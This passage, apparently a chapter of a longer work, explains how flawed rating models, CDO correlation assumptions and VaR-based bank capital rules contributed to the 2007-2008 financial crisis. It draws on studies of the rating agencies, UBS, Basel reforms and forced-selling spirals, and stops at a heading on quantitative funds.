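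The original senior tranches are much less affected. Doubling the default probability to 10% reduces their expected payment by 0.01%, although it lowers their grade to A+. Grades near the top cover very narrow ranges of risk. Annual default rates for the ten investment grades run from 0.02% to only 0.75%, so a small increase in risk can cause a downgrade without much loss of money.

The second CDO is fragile partly because it is built from thin middle tranches, each of which is wiped out if its pool loses 12%. The other reason is that the economists raised the default probability in all 40 pools at once. This works like a shock common to every pool, which the assumption of independent pools had ruled out.

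Coval and colleagues describe their starting correlation as 20%, but their published default rates match a latent correlation of about 0.04, apparently because they gave the common shock a weight of 0.2 instead of √0.2. With a true latent correlation of 0.2, the original senior tranche would lose money in 1.2% of five-year periods, and its rating under the Fitch table would be A− from the start. The senior tranche's AAA rating in the simulation therefore depends on fairly weak correlation between the bonds.

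Default probabilities are also hard to measure as precisely as an AAA grade requires. Heitfield imagined an analyst who knew the correlation and the recovery rate exactly and had 30 years of data on an unlimited number of loans with a true default probability of 10%. Nine times out of ten, the analyst's estimate would fall between about 7.8% and 12.5%. For a senior tranche whose true default probability was 0.91%, the corresponding range would be 0.34% to 1.81%. With only five years of data, it would be 0.03% to 3.5%. Adding more loans doesn't help, because all the loans in a given year share a common shock, so each year supplies only one observation of it. More years of data would help, but subprime mortgage securities dated only from the 1990s.

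### Mortgage bonds inside CDOs

The CDOs that did the most damage resembled the second CDO in the simulation. They pooled mortgage securities that were already tranches, often the BBB ones, which were otherwise hard to sell. According to Moody's, CDOs of structured securities grew from 2.6% of the total in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spears (2014) describe in *'A device for being able to book P&L'* how the agencies rated these products in two steps. One group graded the mortgage securities. A separate group then used those grades, along with methods it had developed for corporate debt, to grade the CDO. The CDO groups had little data on how mortgage securities default together, so they relied largely on judgment. In 2001 Standard & Poor's set the correlation between two securities from the same sector, such as two subprime deals, at 0.3, the same figure it used for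 two companies in one industry.

Slices of large mortgage pools, called tranches, are more likely to fail together than companies are. A company can fail because of a bad product or a dishonest manager, but in a pool of several thousand mortgages, individual misfortunes average out and losses depend almost entirely on shocks common to all the loans. In the one-factor model, two large pools of similar loans exposed to the same shock have the same losses, so their middle tranches fail together and the correlation between them would be close to 1. Actual subprime pools differed by region and lender, so the true correlation was lower, but a nationwide fall in house prices made these differences matter less.

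In Lehman's "meltdown" scenario, a subprime pool loses 17.1%. If every pool in the simulation above lost that much, the original senior tranches, which start to lose money once pool losses pass 12%, would lose about 6% of their value. All 40 middle tranches would lose everything, so the second CDO would pay nothing, even to the holders of its AAA tranches.

Heitfield also shows that a grade does not reveal how much default risk is concentrated in bad economic conditions. He compares an ordinary loan with a senior tranche of a large pool, both with a default probability of about 0.9% and therefore the same grade. In the worst 2% of economic conditions, the loan defaults 8% of the time and the tranche 46%, although the tranche is safer in all other years. This makes the tranche worse for investors, because their other assets also do badly in those conditions. Yet in 2007 Standard & Poor's was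 still telling investors that AAA meant the same credit quality for a corporate bond and a securitized one. Many buyers, including UBS, treated the two as equivalent.

### Downgrades and losses

In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, including 14% of those first rated AAA. Of 30 such tranches that Merrill Lynch had underwritten that year, 27 fell from AAA to junk. An index of BBB subprime securities from early 2007 fell from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

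Heitfield reports that by February 2009, Standard & Poor's had downgraded $660 billion (27%) of the $2.5 trillion in US mortgage securities from 2005–2007 that it had first rated AAA. Including CDOs and similar vehicles that held mortgage securities, the total was $1 trillion (35%) of $2.9 trillion. Subtracting the first figures from the second gives downgrades on roughly $340 billion of the $400 billion in those repackaged products. The published figures are too rounded to give an exact rate, but it was clearly far higher than for the mortgage securities themselves.

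Actual losses are a better test than downgrades, because a downgrade is a change of opinion. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, identified 727 CDOs of asset-backed securities, worth $641 billion, and estimated that about $420 billion of that would eventually be lost. Four firms accounted for more than a quarter of those losses: Citigroup lost $34 billion, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

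In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found a very different result for privately issued US mortgage securities, excluding CDOs. By the end of 2013, those first rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average, and the subprime ones among them had done particularly well. This fits the simulation, in which the senior tranches of the original pools survived large errors in the inputs but the repackaged middle tranches did not. It is also evidence against the common claim that AAA mortgage securities as a class proved worthless.

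Still, a 2.3% loss is high for an AAA security. In Fitch's table, AAA corporate bonds have a ten-year default rate of 0.19%, which means an expected loss of about 0.1% if half the money is recovered. But a single severe downturn can't show that the grades were wrong, because a correctly graded security could lose this much in a rare enough event. The Federal Reserve's rate cuts and mortgage purchases also probably held the losses down by keeping some borrowers in their homes.

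Low final losses did little to help investors who had to sell early. In mid-2008, AAA subprime tranches issued the year before traded at about half their face value. Heitfield attributes part of that discount to scarce liquidity and to investors demanding higher returns for bearing risk. Owners who didn't have to sell could wait and get most of their money back, but a bank that had borrowed overnight against the securities could not. For such a bank, the relevant loss in 2008 was closer to 50% than to 2.3%.

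### David Li's formula

Many accounts blame the losses on one equation, the Gaussian copula. In *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) called it "the formula that killed Wall Street" and attributed it to David X. Li, an actuary and statistician.

The approach predates Li. Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician working on bank loans in California, derived the large-pool formula between 1987 and 1991 (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014, *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*). JPMorgan used the same framework in CreditMetrics, a 1997 program for measuring credit risk. Both models covered a single period and modeled whether a borrower would default, but not when.

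In 2000, Li published a model of the time until default. He borrowed the method from actuaries who priced annuities for married couples. The death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying, and allowing for this "broken heart" effect cut the value of a joint annuity by about 5%. Li treated a company's default like a death and used a copula to link the survival times of different companies. The method suited banks' trading desks, which needed to adjust their hedges daily over the life of a deal.

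An early warning came in May 2005, when Standard & Poor's cut the credit ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. Hedge funds had insured the lowest tranches of corporate CDOs against default and bought insurance on the middle ones. The positions offset each other if credit worsened generally, but trouble at one or two companies threatened only the lowest tranches. Several funds took large losses, and on some days the standard models could not reproduce market prices at any assumed correlation. That September Li told *The Wall Street Journal*, "Very few people understand the essence of the model." He also wrote that the copula was popular because it was simple and that it had little justification in financial economics.

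MacKenzie and Spears interviewed 29 of the industry's modelers, eight of them before the crisis. Of those eight, four of the five who gave an opinion of the copula were critical. Modelers kept using it for organizational reasons. Traders wanted to count a deal's future profits toward that year's bonus, and accountants allowed this only if the valuation came from the model everyone else used. A trader with a better model would have looked wrong until the rest of the market adopted it.

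The trading desks where these modelers worked lost money on corporate CDOs, sometimes a billion dollars at a time, but not enough to sink their banks. MacKenzie and Spears estimate that it took losses of $20 billion to $50 billion to destroy a global bank. Losses that large came from mortgage CDOs, which other departments often built and which got much less scrutiny. One firm that managed mortgage CDOs had no correlation model of its own. The modelers had an obvious motive to blame another department, but the size of the mortgage CDO losses at Citigroup and Merrill Lynch supports their account.

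Li's version was not the main one the agencies used. Standard & Poor's adopted it only in December 2005, and Fitch kept its one-period model, so it is unfair to blame Li in particular. Criticism of the wider family of models is fairer, since the agencies did use it to grade mortgage CDOs. Yet the same equations predict severe losses if the user enters a higher default probability and a correlation near 1 between mortgage securities. This suggests that the main errors were the inputs and the decision to treat tranches as if they were companies.

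The agencies' models also affected the securities they were used to rate, and no choice of inputs would have captured this. Bankers could download the models and so knew how they worked. Two of MacKenzie and Spears' interviewees had used optimization programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce a large AAA tranche. High yields usually mean that investors see more risk than the grade implies, so the programs were in effect searching for the model's mistakes. The CDOs' demand for BBB mortgage securities also displaced the specialist investors who used to examine the loans. The ratings thus helped to make the loans worse, much as loan sales had weakened the link between credit scores and default.

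### Discretion at the rating agencies

A different explanation is that the agencies bent their own rules. Banks that issued CDOs paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. Coval and colleagues cite an April 2007 email that US regulators later published. In it, an analyst said her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, then added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it."

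*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, by Griffin and Tang, compares the assumptions of two teams at one large agency. The ratings team dealt with the banks and assigned the grades, and the surveillance team used the same model to monitor the CDOs afterwards. The comparison covers 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007 for which both teams' figures dated from within 180 days of each other. The surveillance team assumed a higher correlation than the ratings team for 59% of the CDOs and a lower one for 39%. It judged the collateral at least one grade worse for 37% and at least one grade better for 10%.

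The gap was already large before 2007, and it persisted for CDOs that had bought nearly all their assets by the time of the rating, so the turn in the housing market does not fully explain it. The surveillance team's figures also predicted later downgrades. By those figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test, yet the agency had not changed the ratings.

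On average, the surveillance team's figures put portfolio risk about 5% higher, a gap too small to explain the collapse by itself. Griffin and Tang estimated that the average difference in correlation raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by about 9%, while holding asset-backed securities instead of corporate debt multiplied those odds by 19. However, comparing the two teams' figures can't reveal mistakes that both teams made, and both used the same model.

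The agency's departures from its model seem to have mattered more. In separate work, Griffin and Tang found that the agency made large adjustments beyond its standard model when it granted AAA ratings. If it had followed the model and its published default standards, the tranches it rated AAA would have been rated BBB on average. It is therefore hard to blame the mathematics alone, though those BBB ratings would still have depended on the low correlations the model assumed between mortgage securities.

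## Measuring bank risk and setting capital

Banks that bought AAA mortgage tranches relied on both the ratings and a VaR that they calculated every evening for their trading positions. The rules of the Basel Committee, the international body of bank regulators, tied required capital to that VaR.

### How historical simulation works

The most common method was historical simulation. In the standard version, the bank takes the market moves of each of, say, the past 500 trading days and works out what each day's moves would do to its current positions. The fifth worst of the 500 results is the 1% VaR. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examined five large US banks, three of which used this version.

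Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of bonds after two calm years. The five worst days in its data would have cost it $9, $8, $7, $6 and $5 million, so its VaR is $5 million. Then the market falls and the bonds lose $30 million a day. For simplicity, assume the bank keeps its position at $1 billion and the old bad days all remain in the data for now.

| $30 million losses so far | Five worst days in the data ($ million) | VaR for the next day ($ million) |
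|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 30, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 30, 30, 9, 8, 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 |

The first loss is six times the VaR, and the bank has five exceedances in a row before the VaR rises to $30 million. It then stays there for nearly two years, even if the market calms down within a week.

A longer window reacts even more slowly. UBS used five years of data, about 1,250 trading days, so it would have needed about a dozen bad days to produce the same jump. The five US banks used windows of one to five years, and their market data were on average about a month out of date.

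### From risk figures to required capital

Basel I, the first international capital agreement, was introduced in 1988 and covered loans. It sorted assets into five classes with risk weights from zero to 100%, and required banks to have capital equal to 8% of the weighted total. A $100 loan to a company therefore required $8 of capital. A $100 home loan, weighted at 50%, required $4, and a loan to the government of a rich country required nothing.

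In 1996 the Basel Committee let banks use their own value-at-risk (VaR) models to set capital for trading positions. VaR here was the loss a bank should exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. The bank had to hold at least three times its average VaR over the past 60 trading days, or its latest VaR if that was higher. With an average VaR of $400 million and a multiplier of three, it needed $1.2 billion in capital. The multiplier rose once losses had exceeded the bank's one-day VaR five times in a year, and reached four at ten times, which would raise the requirement in this example to $1.6 billion.

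Basel II, which the committee agreed in 2004, extended internal models to loans and offered lower capital requirements to banks that adopted them. In their 2012 speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros described how complex capital calculations had become. Under Basel I, a bank could work out its capital ratio with pen and paper. A generation later, a large bank needed several million calculations, and many of the inputs were estimates from short histories. Market-risk models often used less than five years of data.

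### Five US banks before and after June 2007

O'Brien and Szerszen, two Federal Reserve economists, compared the daily VaRs and trading results that banks report to the Fed. Before June 2007, most of the banks had almost no days when losses exceeded VaR. Their VaRs were on average about twice the actual loss at the threshold of the worst 1% of days. This is partly because trading results include fees and interest, while VaR covers only changes in the value of positions.

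From June 2007, the banks' VaR estimates instead understated risk. Losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. At those two banks, average VaR was at most 30% of the loss threshold for the worst 1% of days. The days when losses exceeded VaR also came in clusters.

Over the whole period, however, four of the five banks had exceedance rates statistically consistent with 1%, so they would have passed a test that only counted exceedances. But nearly all the exceedances fell in the crisis, when a bank had little time to recover from one loss before the next. Clustering therefore matters at least as much as the average rate for judging whether a bank can survive.

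The clusters arose because VaR adjusted slowly, as in the example above. At least three-quarters of the variation in the size of the banks' daily gains and losses came from swings lasting less than three months, while most of the variation in their VaRs came from longer swings.

O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) added the years after the crisis in a later version, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, and found that the banks' VaRs were too high again in those years. Crisis days that remained in the data may explain part of this, but they can't explain all of it, because historical simulations that the economists ran on the banks' own trading results were mostly unbiased in the same period.

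### Reacting faster to volatility

O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated VaRs with GARCH models, which assume that large market moves tend to follow other large moves. (The letters stand for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity.) The basic version forecasts tomorrow's variance, the square of the standard deviation σ, as

σ²(t) = b₀ + b₁ · σ²(t−1) + b₂ · ε²(t−1)

where ε(t−1) is the latest day's surprise gain or loss. Take b₀ = 0.02, b₁ = 0.90 and b₂ = 0.08, and measure returns in percent. If σ is 1% and the portfolio suddenly loses 5%, the next day's σ is the square root of 0.02 + 0.90 + 2.00, or 1.7%. With a normal distribution, the 1% VaR rises overnight from 2.3% to 4.0% of the portfolio. In a historical simulation with 500 days of data, the same loss would only move the VaR from the fifth-worst old day to the fourth-worst.

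Before June 2007, losses exceeded the GARCH VaRs on 0.9% of days on average, close to the intended 1%. During the crisis, losses exceeded them too often, but less often than they exceeded the banks' own VaRs, and these exceedances showed little clustering. The improvement was greatest at the two banks with the worst records.

GARCH models overreacted to single large losses. The VaRs of the three better banks generally predicted the next day's volatility slightly more accurately. Those banks knew their current holdings, while the GARCH models used only past trading results, some from positions the bank had already sold. O'Brien and Szerszen suggest combining the two methods by revaluing today's positions at past prices and fitting a volatility model to the results.

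This would improve a daily warning system but be less useful for setting capital. A GARCH VaR rises only after large moves have begun. Before the crisis, the economists' VaRs were more accurate than the banks' because they were lower, so capital rules based on them would have let the banks enter the crisis with less capital.

### "25 standard deviations"

In August 2007, David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, explained losses at the firm's quantitative hedge funds by telling the *Financial Times* that Goldman was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. If daily returns follow a normal distribution, the probability of a loss that large is about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸, or one day in roughly 10¹³⁵ years. Several such days in a row are overwhelming evidence that the assumed distribution was wrong.

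One error was probably that the funds underestimated the standard deviation because they measured it in calm markets. Jorion estimates that the S&P 500's daily volatility averaged 0.7% from 2004 to 2006. On October 15, 2008, the index fell by 9%, or 13 of those standard deviations. If the true standard deviation in August 2007 was five times what the funds assumed, their 25-standard-deviation losses were 5-standard-deviation losses. Under a normal distribution, even these should occur only once in about 14,000 years.

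The other likely error is the assumed shape of the distribution, because extreme days are far more common in markets than under a bell curve. Statisticians often instead use Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails. With three degrees of freedom, a common choice for very fat tails, a 5-standard-deviation loss occurs about once every two and a half years. Volatility also persists, so another such day is more likely soon after the first. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how two ordinary mistakes can make a bad week look impossible. The mistakes don't explain why so many funds lost money at once, which had more to do with the funds' own selling.

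Goldman's VaR for the whole firm held up well that year. Jorion collected the exceedances that five banks reported:

| Bank | VaR confidence level | Expected per year | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 13 | 0 | 27 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| UBS | 99% | 3 | 0 | 29 |

Merrill Lynch, which is not in the table, admitted that VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses", according to the trade article *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007). Goldman had treated losses above its VaR as a warning. When its mortgage desk lost more than its VaR for several days in a row in December 2006, the firm investigated and then cut its exposure.

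### How UBS lost sight of $50 billion

All 29 exceedances at UBS came in the second half of 2007 and were the bank's first since 1998. UBS's *Annual Report* for 2007 also shows that its average one-day VaR fell slightly, from CHF 173 million in 2006 to CHF 165 million in 2007.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission investigated the losses and summarized its findings in *Subprime Crisis* (2008). The largest losses came from "super senior" tranches, the safest slices of mortgage CDOs, which ranked above the other AAA tranches. UBS created CDOs and sold most of their tranches, but the super senior ones paid so little interest that outside investors didn't want them. UBS's high credit rating let it borrow cheaply, so it kept them and earned the small difference between their interest and its borrowing costs. It had to hold a great many to make this worthwhile, and by the summer of 2007 it had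 about $50 billion of them.

Because UBS treated these holdings as AAA corporate bonds, they barely affected its VaR. If such bonds had lost 0.1% on the bad days that determined the VaR, the $50 billion would have added at most $50 million to it. UBS eventually wrote the super senior tranches down by $21.7 billion, about 43% of the $50 billion and about half of the bank's total write-downs of $42.8 billion.

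Hedging hid the position further, because UBS's reports to senior managers left out any holding that it considered fully hedged, including some on which it had bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses. For other holdings, UBS relied on protection from specialist bond insurers, but it did not allow for the risk that the conditions that damaged the CDOs would also get these insurers into trouble.

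Other checks relied on similar assumptions. UBS based its stress tests on historical statistics, and its risk managers had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. Traders thought they could sell the super senior tranches at short notice. The internal auditors pointed out that an AAA CDO tranche, unlike an ordinary AAA bond, can lose its protection suddenly in a falling market. A committee then asked for a detailed review, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

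The regulator found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken excessive risks to earn bonuses. UBS added to its super senior holdings in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests that its managers believed their own figures. But the regulator relied heavily on UBS's own inquiry and on interviews with its staff, so it was poorly placed to uncover bad faith.

Capital requirements were based on the same figures. UBS reported CHF 19.9 billion of risk-weighted assets for market risk at the end of 2006, which at 8% means about CHF 1.6 billion of required capital for all its trading. Its write-downs on super senior tranches alone were more than ten times that amount. By the end of 2007 the requirement had more than doubled, partly because the exceedances had raised the multiplier. Over the same year, losses helped to reduce UBS's core capital from CHF 40.5 billion to CHF 32.8 billion.

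At the start of 2008, UBS removed some old mortgage positions from its VaR calculation because it could not sell them within the ten days the calculation assumed. With up-to-date market data, their contribution to the investment bank's VaR would have more than tripled from about CHF 260 million.

Better data on CDO prices would probably not have solved the problem, because those prices had also been calm before 2007. A limit on the face value of the holdings would have worked whatever the model assumed. The Swiss regulator noted that most of UBS's business lines had no such limit.

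### Simple and complex capital ratios

Haldane and Madouros make a similar argument about the capital rules as a whole. They compare the risk-weighted capital ratio with the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total unweighted assets. The leverage ratio is the inverse of leverage, so a higher ratio means less borrowing. Suppose two banks each have $4 of capital for every $100 of assets, but one holds home loans with a weight of 50% and the other holds AAA tranches with a weight of 20%. Both have a leverage ratio of 4%, but their risk-weighted ratios are 8% and 20%, which makes the second bank look much safer. That impression is wrong if the tranches are riskier than their rating implies.

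A bank can have a high ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets and a low ratio of capital to total assets. At the end of 2006, for example, UBS's core capital was 11.9% of its risk-weighted assets but less than 2% of its total assets, which were well over CHF 2 trillion.

Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks worldwide with assets of more than $100 billion at the end of 2006. They counted 37 as failures, meaning that the bank went through a formal resolution or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted capital ratios of failed and surviving banks did not differ significantly, but the failed banks' leverage ratios were significantly lower, by 1.2 percentage points on average. The market value of a bank's shares divided by its unweighted assets explained failure better than the leverage ratio, with about ten times the explanatory power of the risk-weighted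 ratio.

Among about 8,500 mostly small US banks, 442 of which failed, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure but the leverage ratio did not, the reverse of the earlier result. One explanation is that risk weights work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to measure. The other is that US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio. A bank near that minimum can raise its profits by swapping safe assets for risky ones without changing its leverage ratio, which makes the ratio less informative.

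The second explanation weakens the case for relying on leverage ratios. Many of the large foreign banks in the first sample faced no minimum leverage ratio before the crisis, so they had little reason to manipulate their ratios. If regulators had been enforcing a minimum, the ratio might have predicted failure less well.

Haldane and Madouros also tested how much data a complex model needs. They simulated returns from a complicated GARCH process and found that a model of the correct form forecast volatility better than the simplest GARCH model only with more than 100,000 days of data, or about 400 years. With less data, the errors in estimating the extra parameters outweighed the benefit of having the right equation. In tests on actual share prices, simple averages that gave more weight to recent days increasingly outperformed GARCH as the number of shares in the portfolio grew.

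This is consistent with O'Brien and Szerszen's results, because their most successful model was the simplest GARCH, applied to a single series of trading results for each bank. The same model performed best in the simulation. The models that did badly either had more parameters or had to estimate how a large number of assets move together. Combined, the two sets of results favor models that react quickly and have few parameters.

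More detailed risk models are sometimes worth using. *Systemic Risk Surveillance* (Dimitriadis and Hoga, 2026) tested forecasts of how badly US bank shares would do when the whole market was in trouble. A model with fixed correlations proved inadequate in volatile periods such as the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, but the tests did not reject a model that let correlations change.

The Bank of England later published a more cautious version of the argument. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) conclude that simple methods can "sometimes" beat complex ones for setting capital requirements, especially when data are scarce. The paper's support for the argument is not fully independent, because two of its eight authors had done the research on large banks that Haldane and Madouros used. Still, its qualified conclusion fits the evidence better than a general rule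 that simple methods are best.

Lenders with safe assets object to a strict leverage ratio. British building societies mostly make home loans, and in *Responses to questions in the Leverage Ratio Review Interim Report*, their trade body, the BSA, accepts the ratio as a cross-check but not as a parallel set of requirements. The BSA has an obvious interest in this position, but its point is sound. A leverage ratio requires the same capital for a well-secured mortgage as for a loan to a struggling company, so if it is stricter than the risk-based requirement, it encourages lenders to make the riskier loan.

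Haldane and Madouros wanted to keep risk weights, but with simpler, standard weights in place of internal models, and to give a leverage ratio at least equal standing. The new international minimum for that ratio was 3%. In their sample, a minimum of about 4% would have separated failed banks from survivors with the fewest errors, and guarding the largest banks against failure would have taken more than 7%.

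### What replaced the old rules

That 3% minimum was part of Basel III, the agreement that followed the crisis. In 2017 the Basel Committee added a floor under the results of internal models. Once it is fully in force, a bank's models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The committee also stopped banks from using their own estimates of some inputs, such as how much they would recover from large companies that default. In *Regulatory complexity uncertainty and systemic risk*, Trapanese sees the final agreement as a step towards simplicity, although internal models remain in use.

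The committee's 2019 standard for trading positions replaces VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond a cutoff. In the example at the start of this section, the five worst days cost $9, $8, $7, $6 and $5 million. If the worst day had cost $200 million, the 1% VaR would still be $5 million, but the average of the five losses would rise from $7 million to about $45 million.

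The new standard averages the worst 2.5% of outcomes and uses data from a period of severe stress, so a few calm years can't lower the requirement as they did before 2007. It assumes some assets take much longer than ten days to sell. Each trading desk must pass tests before it can use an internal model, and banks may not use internal models for securitized debt such as CDO tranches.

The ban on models for securitized debt probably matters more in a case like UBS than the change of formula, because an expected shortfall based on AAA corporate bonds would also have looked small. Expected shortfall is hard to estimate since it depends on the rarest days. O'Brien and Szerszen's estimates for their five banks were reasonably accurate before the crisis but too low during it.

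Governments have adopted the package slowly. The EU applied most of it from January 2025 but has postponed the trading rules more than once, most recently in 2025, when it moved them to January 2027. The UK set its main start date for January 2027, and in July 2025 its regulator proposed delaying the new internal models for trading risk by another year.

US regulators published a stricter version in July 2023, which would have stopped large banks from using internal models to set capital for loans. Banks campaigned against it, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a milder plan. In November 2025, regulators also relaxed the extra leverage requirement for the largest US banks. They argued that the requirement had become the binding limit for some of these banks and discouraged them from holding safe government bonds. The building societies had raised much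 the same objection.

Supervisors have also issued guidance on how banks should check the models they still use. US regulators issued guidance in 2026 that revises their 2011 approach. UK principles in force since May 2024 make boards responsible for model risk and require reviewers independent of a model's developers. The European Central Bank updated its guide to internal models in July 2025.

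## How forced selling made risk models wrong

VaR models estimate future price swings from past ones, which works only if the models' users don't move prices much themselves. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) argued that this condition fails just when banks need a risk model. In the paper's account, endogenous risk arises when traders' reactions to prices also move prices.

### Roulette, poker and a footbridge

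Danielsson and Shin argue that standard risk models treat markets like roulette, where bets don't affect the wheel, rather than poker, where the result depends on how the other players act. This does little harm while each trader is small, or while traders hold different enough positions that some buy when others sell. The models go wrong when much of the market holds similar positions and sells on the same signal, because they rely on price history from a time when these traders weren't all selling.

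Their main illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that swayed violently on the day it opened, June 10, 2000, and then stayed closed for more than 18 months. Each person walking across pushes the bridge slightly left and right. When thousands of people walk independently, these pushes should roughly cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone shifted their balance at the same moment, which moved it further. In later tests, the sway grew only slightly as the number of people rose to 156, but ten more made it sharply worse, so an engineer with data on crowds of up to 150 would have had no reason to worry.

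Something similar happened to share prices in October 1987. Many funds used "portfolio insurance", a trading rule that limited their losses by selling shares as prices fell. Funds managed about $100 billion under formal programs of this kind, roughly 3% of the market's value. Between October 14 and 16 the market fell by about 10%. The rule required about $12 billion of sales, but the funds had made only about $4 billion of them by the weekend. They still had about $8 billion to sell when the market opened on Monday, October 19, the day of the crash. The rule depended on a fund always being able to sell at close to the last price, which was possible for one fund but not for all of them at once.

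During the crisis Danielsson repeated the argument in *Blame The Models*, a RealClearMarkets column. He thought banks could ignore endogenous risk on calm days. He also thought models were useful for small, frequent losses because a bank can check those forecasts against results, which it can't do for a loss expected once in a thousand years.

### Leverage under a VaR limit

Adrian and Shin (2008), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, worked out what happens to a bank that always keeps its VaR equal to its equity. Write v for VaR per dollar of assets, A for assets and E for equity. The rule is then

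E = v × A, so leverage = A / E = 1 / v

A bank with $10 million of equity and a v of 4% can hold $250 million of assets, a leverage of 25. If prices fall by 1%, the bank loses $2.5 million. It now has $7.5 million of equity and $247.5 million of assets, so its leverage has risen to 33. At a v of 4% it may hold only $187.5 million (7.5 / 0.04) and must sell $60 million. If the fall in prices also raises v to 5%, it may hold only $150 million and must sell $97.5 million.

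These sales lower prices again. Suppose that every $10 million of sales lowers prices by 0.1%. A single bank of this size would rarely have such an effect, so the example stands for a group of banks with the same assets. Suppose also that the bank completes each sale before the price drops, which is a generous assumption.

| $ million | v stays at 4% | v rises to 5%, then 6% |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 60 | 97.5 |
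| Further fall in prices | 0.6% | about 1% |
| Equity after that fall | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Second sale | 27 | 48 |
| Assets left | 159 | 101 |

After the second sale lowers prices further, the original 1% fall has grown to about 1.9% in the first case and 2.4% in the second case. Data from years when banks had room to spare under their limits would include only the 1% fall.

Like the bridge, the loop has a threshold, past which each sale is larger than the one before. If every $10 million of sales lowered prices by 0.25% instead of 0.1%, the second sale in the first column would be $67.5 million, larger than the first. The rule works in the other direction during a boom. If v falls from 4% to 3% in quiet markets, the same $10 million of equity supports $333 million of assets, and the extra buying pushes prices up.

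No bank applies the rule literally to its published VaR. UBS's average one-day VaR in 2007 was about 0.5% of its core capital. But a bank that keeps its published VaR at any fixed fraction of equity will change its leverage by the same percentages as in the example.

### Losses and margins

Lenders can produce the same result without a VaR limit. In *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen modeled traders who borrow against the securities they buy. If the lender finances 96% of the price, the trader must supply the other 4%, called the margin, so $10 million of equity supports at most $250 million of assets. Maximum leverage is 1 divided by the margin, so the table above also applies to these traders, with the margin in place of v.

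The first column shows what economists call a loss spiral. Traders lose money on their holdings, sell to stay within their limit, and lose more because the sales lower prices. The second column adds a margin spiral, in which lenders also ask for more margin after each fall in prices. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, traders normally keep the market liquid by buying what others need to sell. As their funding shrinks, they buy less, so selling becomes harder and prices swing more. Lenders then worry about the value of their collateral and raise margins, which reduces the traders' funding again.

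In the model, liquidity can vanish suddenly. The market works well while funding stays above a certain level, but once funding falls to that level, even a tiny further loss pushes the market into a state with high margins and few buyers. A risk manager who extrapolated from the effects of earlier, similar losses would not foresee this. Real margins have moved as the model assumes; for example, they climbed over several days after the 1987 crash.

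### Five investment banks

Adrian and Shin compared the rule with the accounts of Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Between 1994 and mid-2011, when the group's assets changed by one dollar over a quarter, its debt typically changed by more than 99 cents and its equity by less than one cent. So the banks raised their leverage by borrowing to buy assets, and lowered it by selling assets and repaying debt.

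The group's average leverage then fell by more than five pre-2007 standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008. Its VaR per dollar of assets rose by more than fifteen pre-2007 standard deviations over the whole crisis. The ratio of VaR to equity barely changed, as the rule predicts.

The published version, Adrian and Shin's *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (2014), has weaker results for individual firms. Under the rule, leverage should fall by 1% whenever VaR per dollar of assets rises by 1%. For the five investment banks, it fell by only 0.38% to 0.48%, so if VaR per dollar doubled, leverage would fall by about a quarter rather than half. Annual changes at eight large banks showed a nearly one-for-one relationship during the crisis, but these are averages over only a few quarters. Three of the five investment banks also failed or agreed to a takeover in 2008.

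Part of the fit is arithmetic. Leverage multiplied by VaR per dollar of assets always equals VaR divided by equity. If VaR divided by equity stays constant for any reason, leverage and VaR per dollar must move in opposite directions by the same factor. Suppose lenders force a bank to halve its assets, and it sells holdings that added almost nothing to its VaR. Its leverage halves and its VaR per dollar roughly doubles, as they would under the rule, even if nobody at the bank looked at VaR when deciding what to sell.

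In Adrian and Shin's model, the rule comes from lenders. A bank can buy good securities or worse ones that have a lower average return but a larger possible gain. Since the owners can lose no more than their equity, a bank with a lot of debt is tempted to gamble on the worse ones. Its lenders know this, so they limit how much it can borrow. When extreme losses become more likely, the lenders tighten the limit, and under fairly general assumptions they tighten it just enough to keep the bank's probability of failure constant. The lenders' limit therefore makes the bank behave as if it had a VaR limit.

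### Quantitative funds in August 2007

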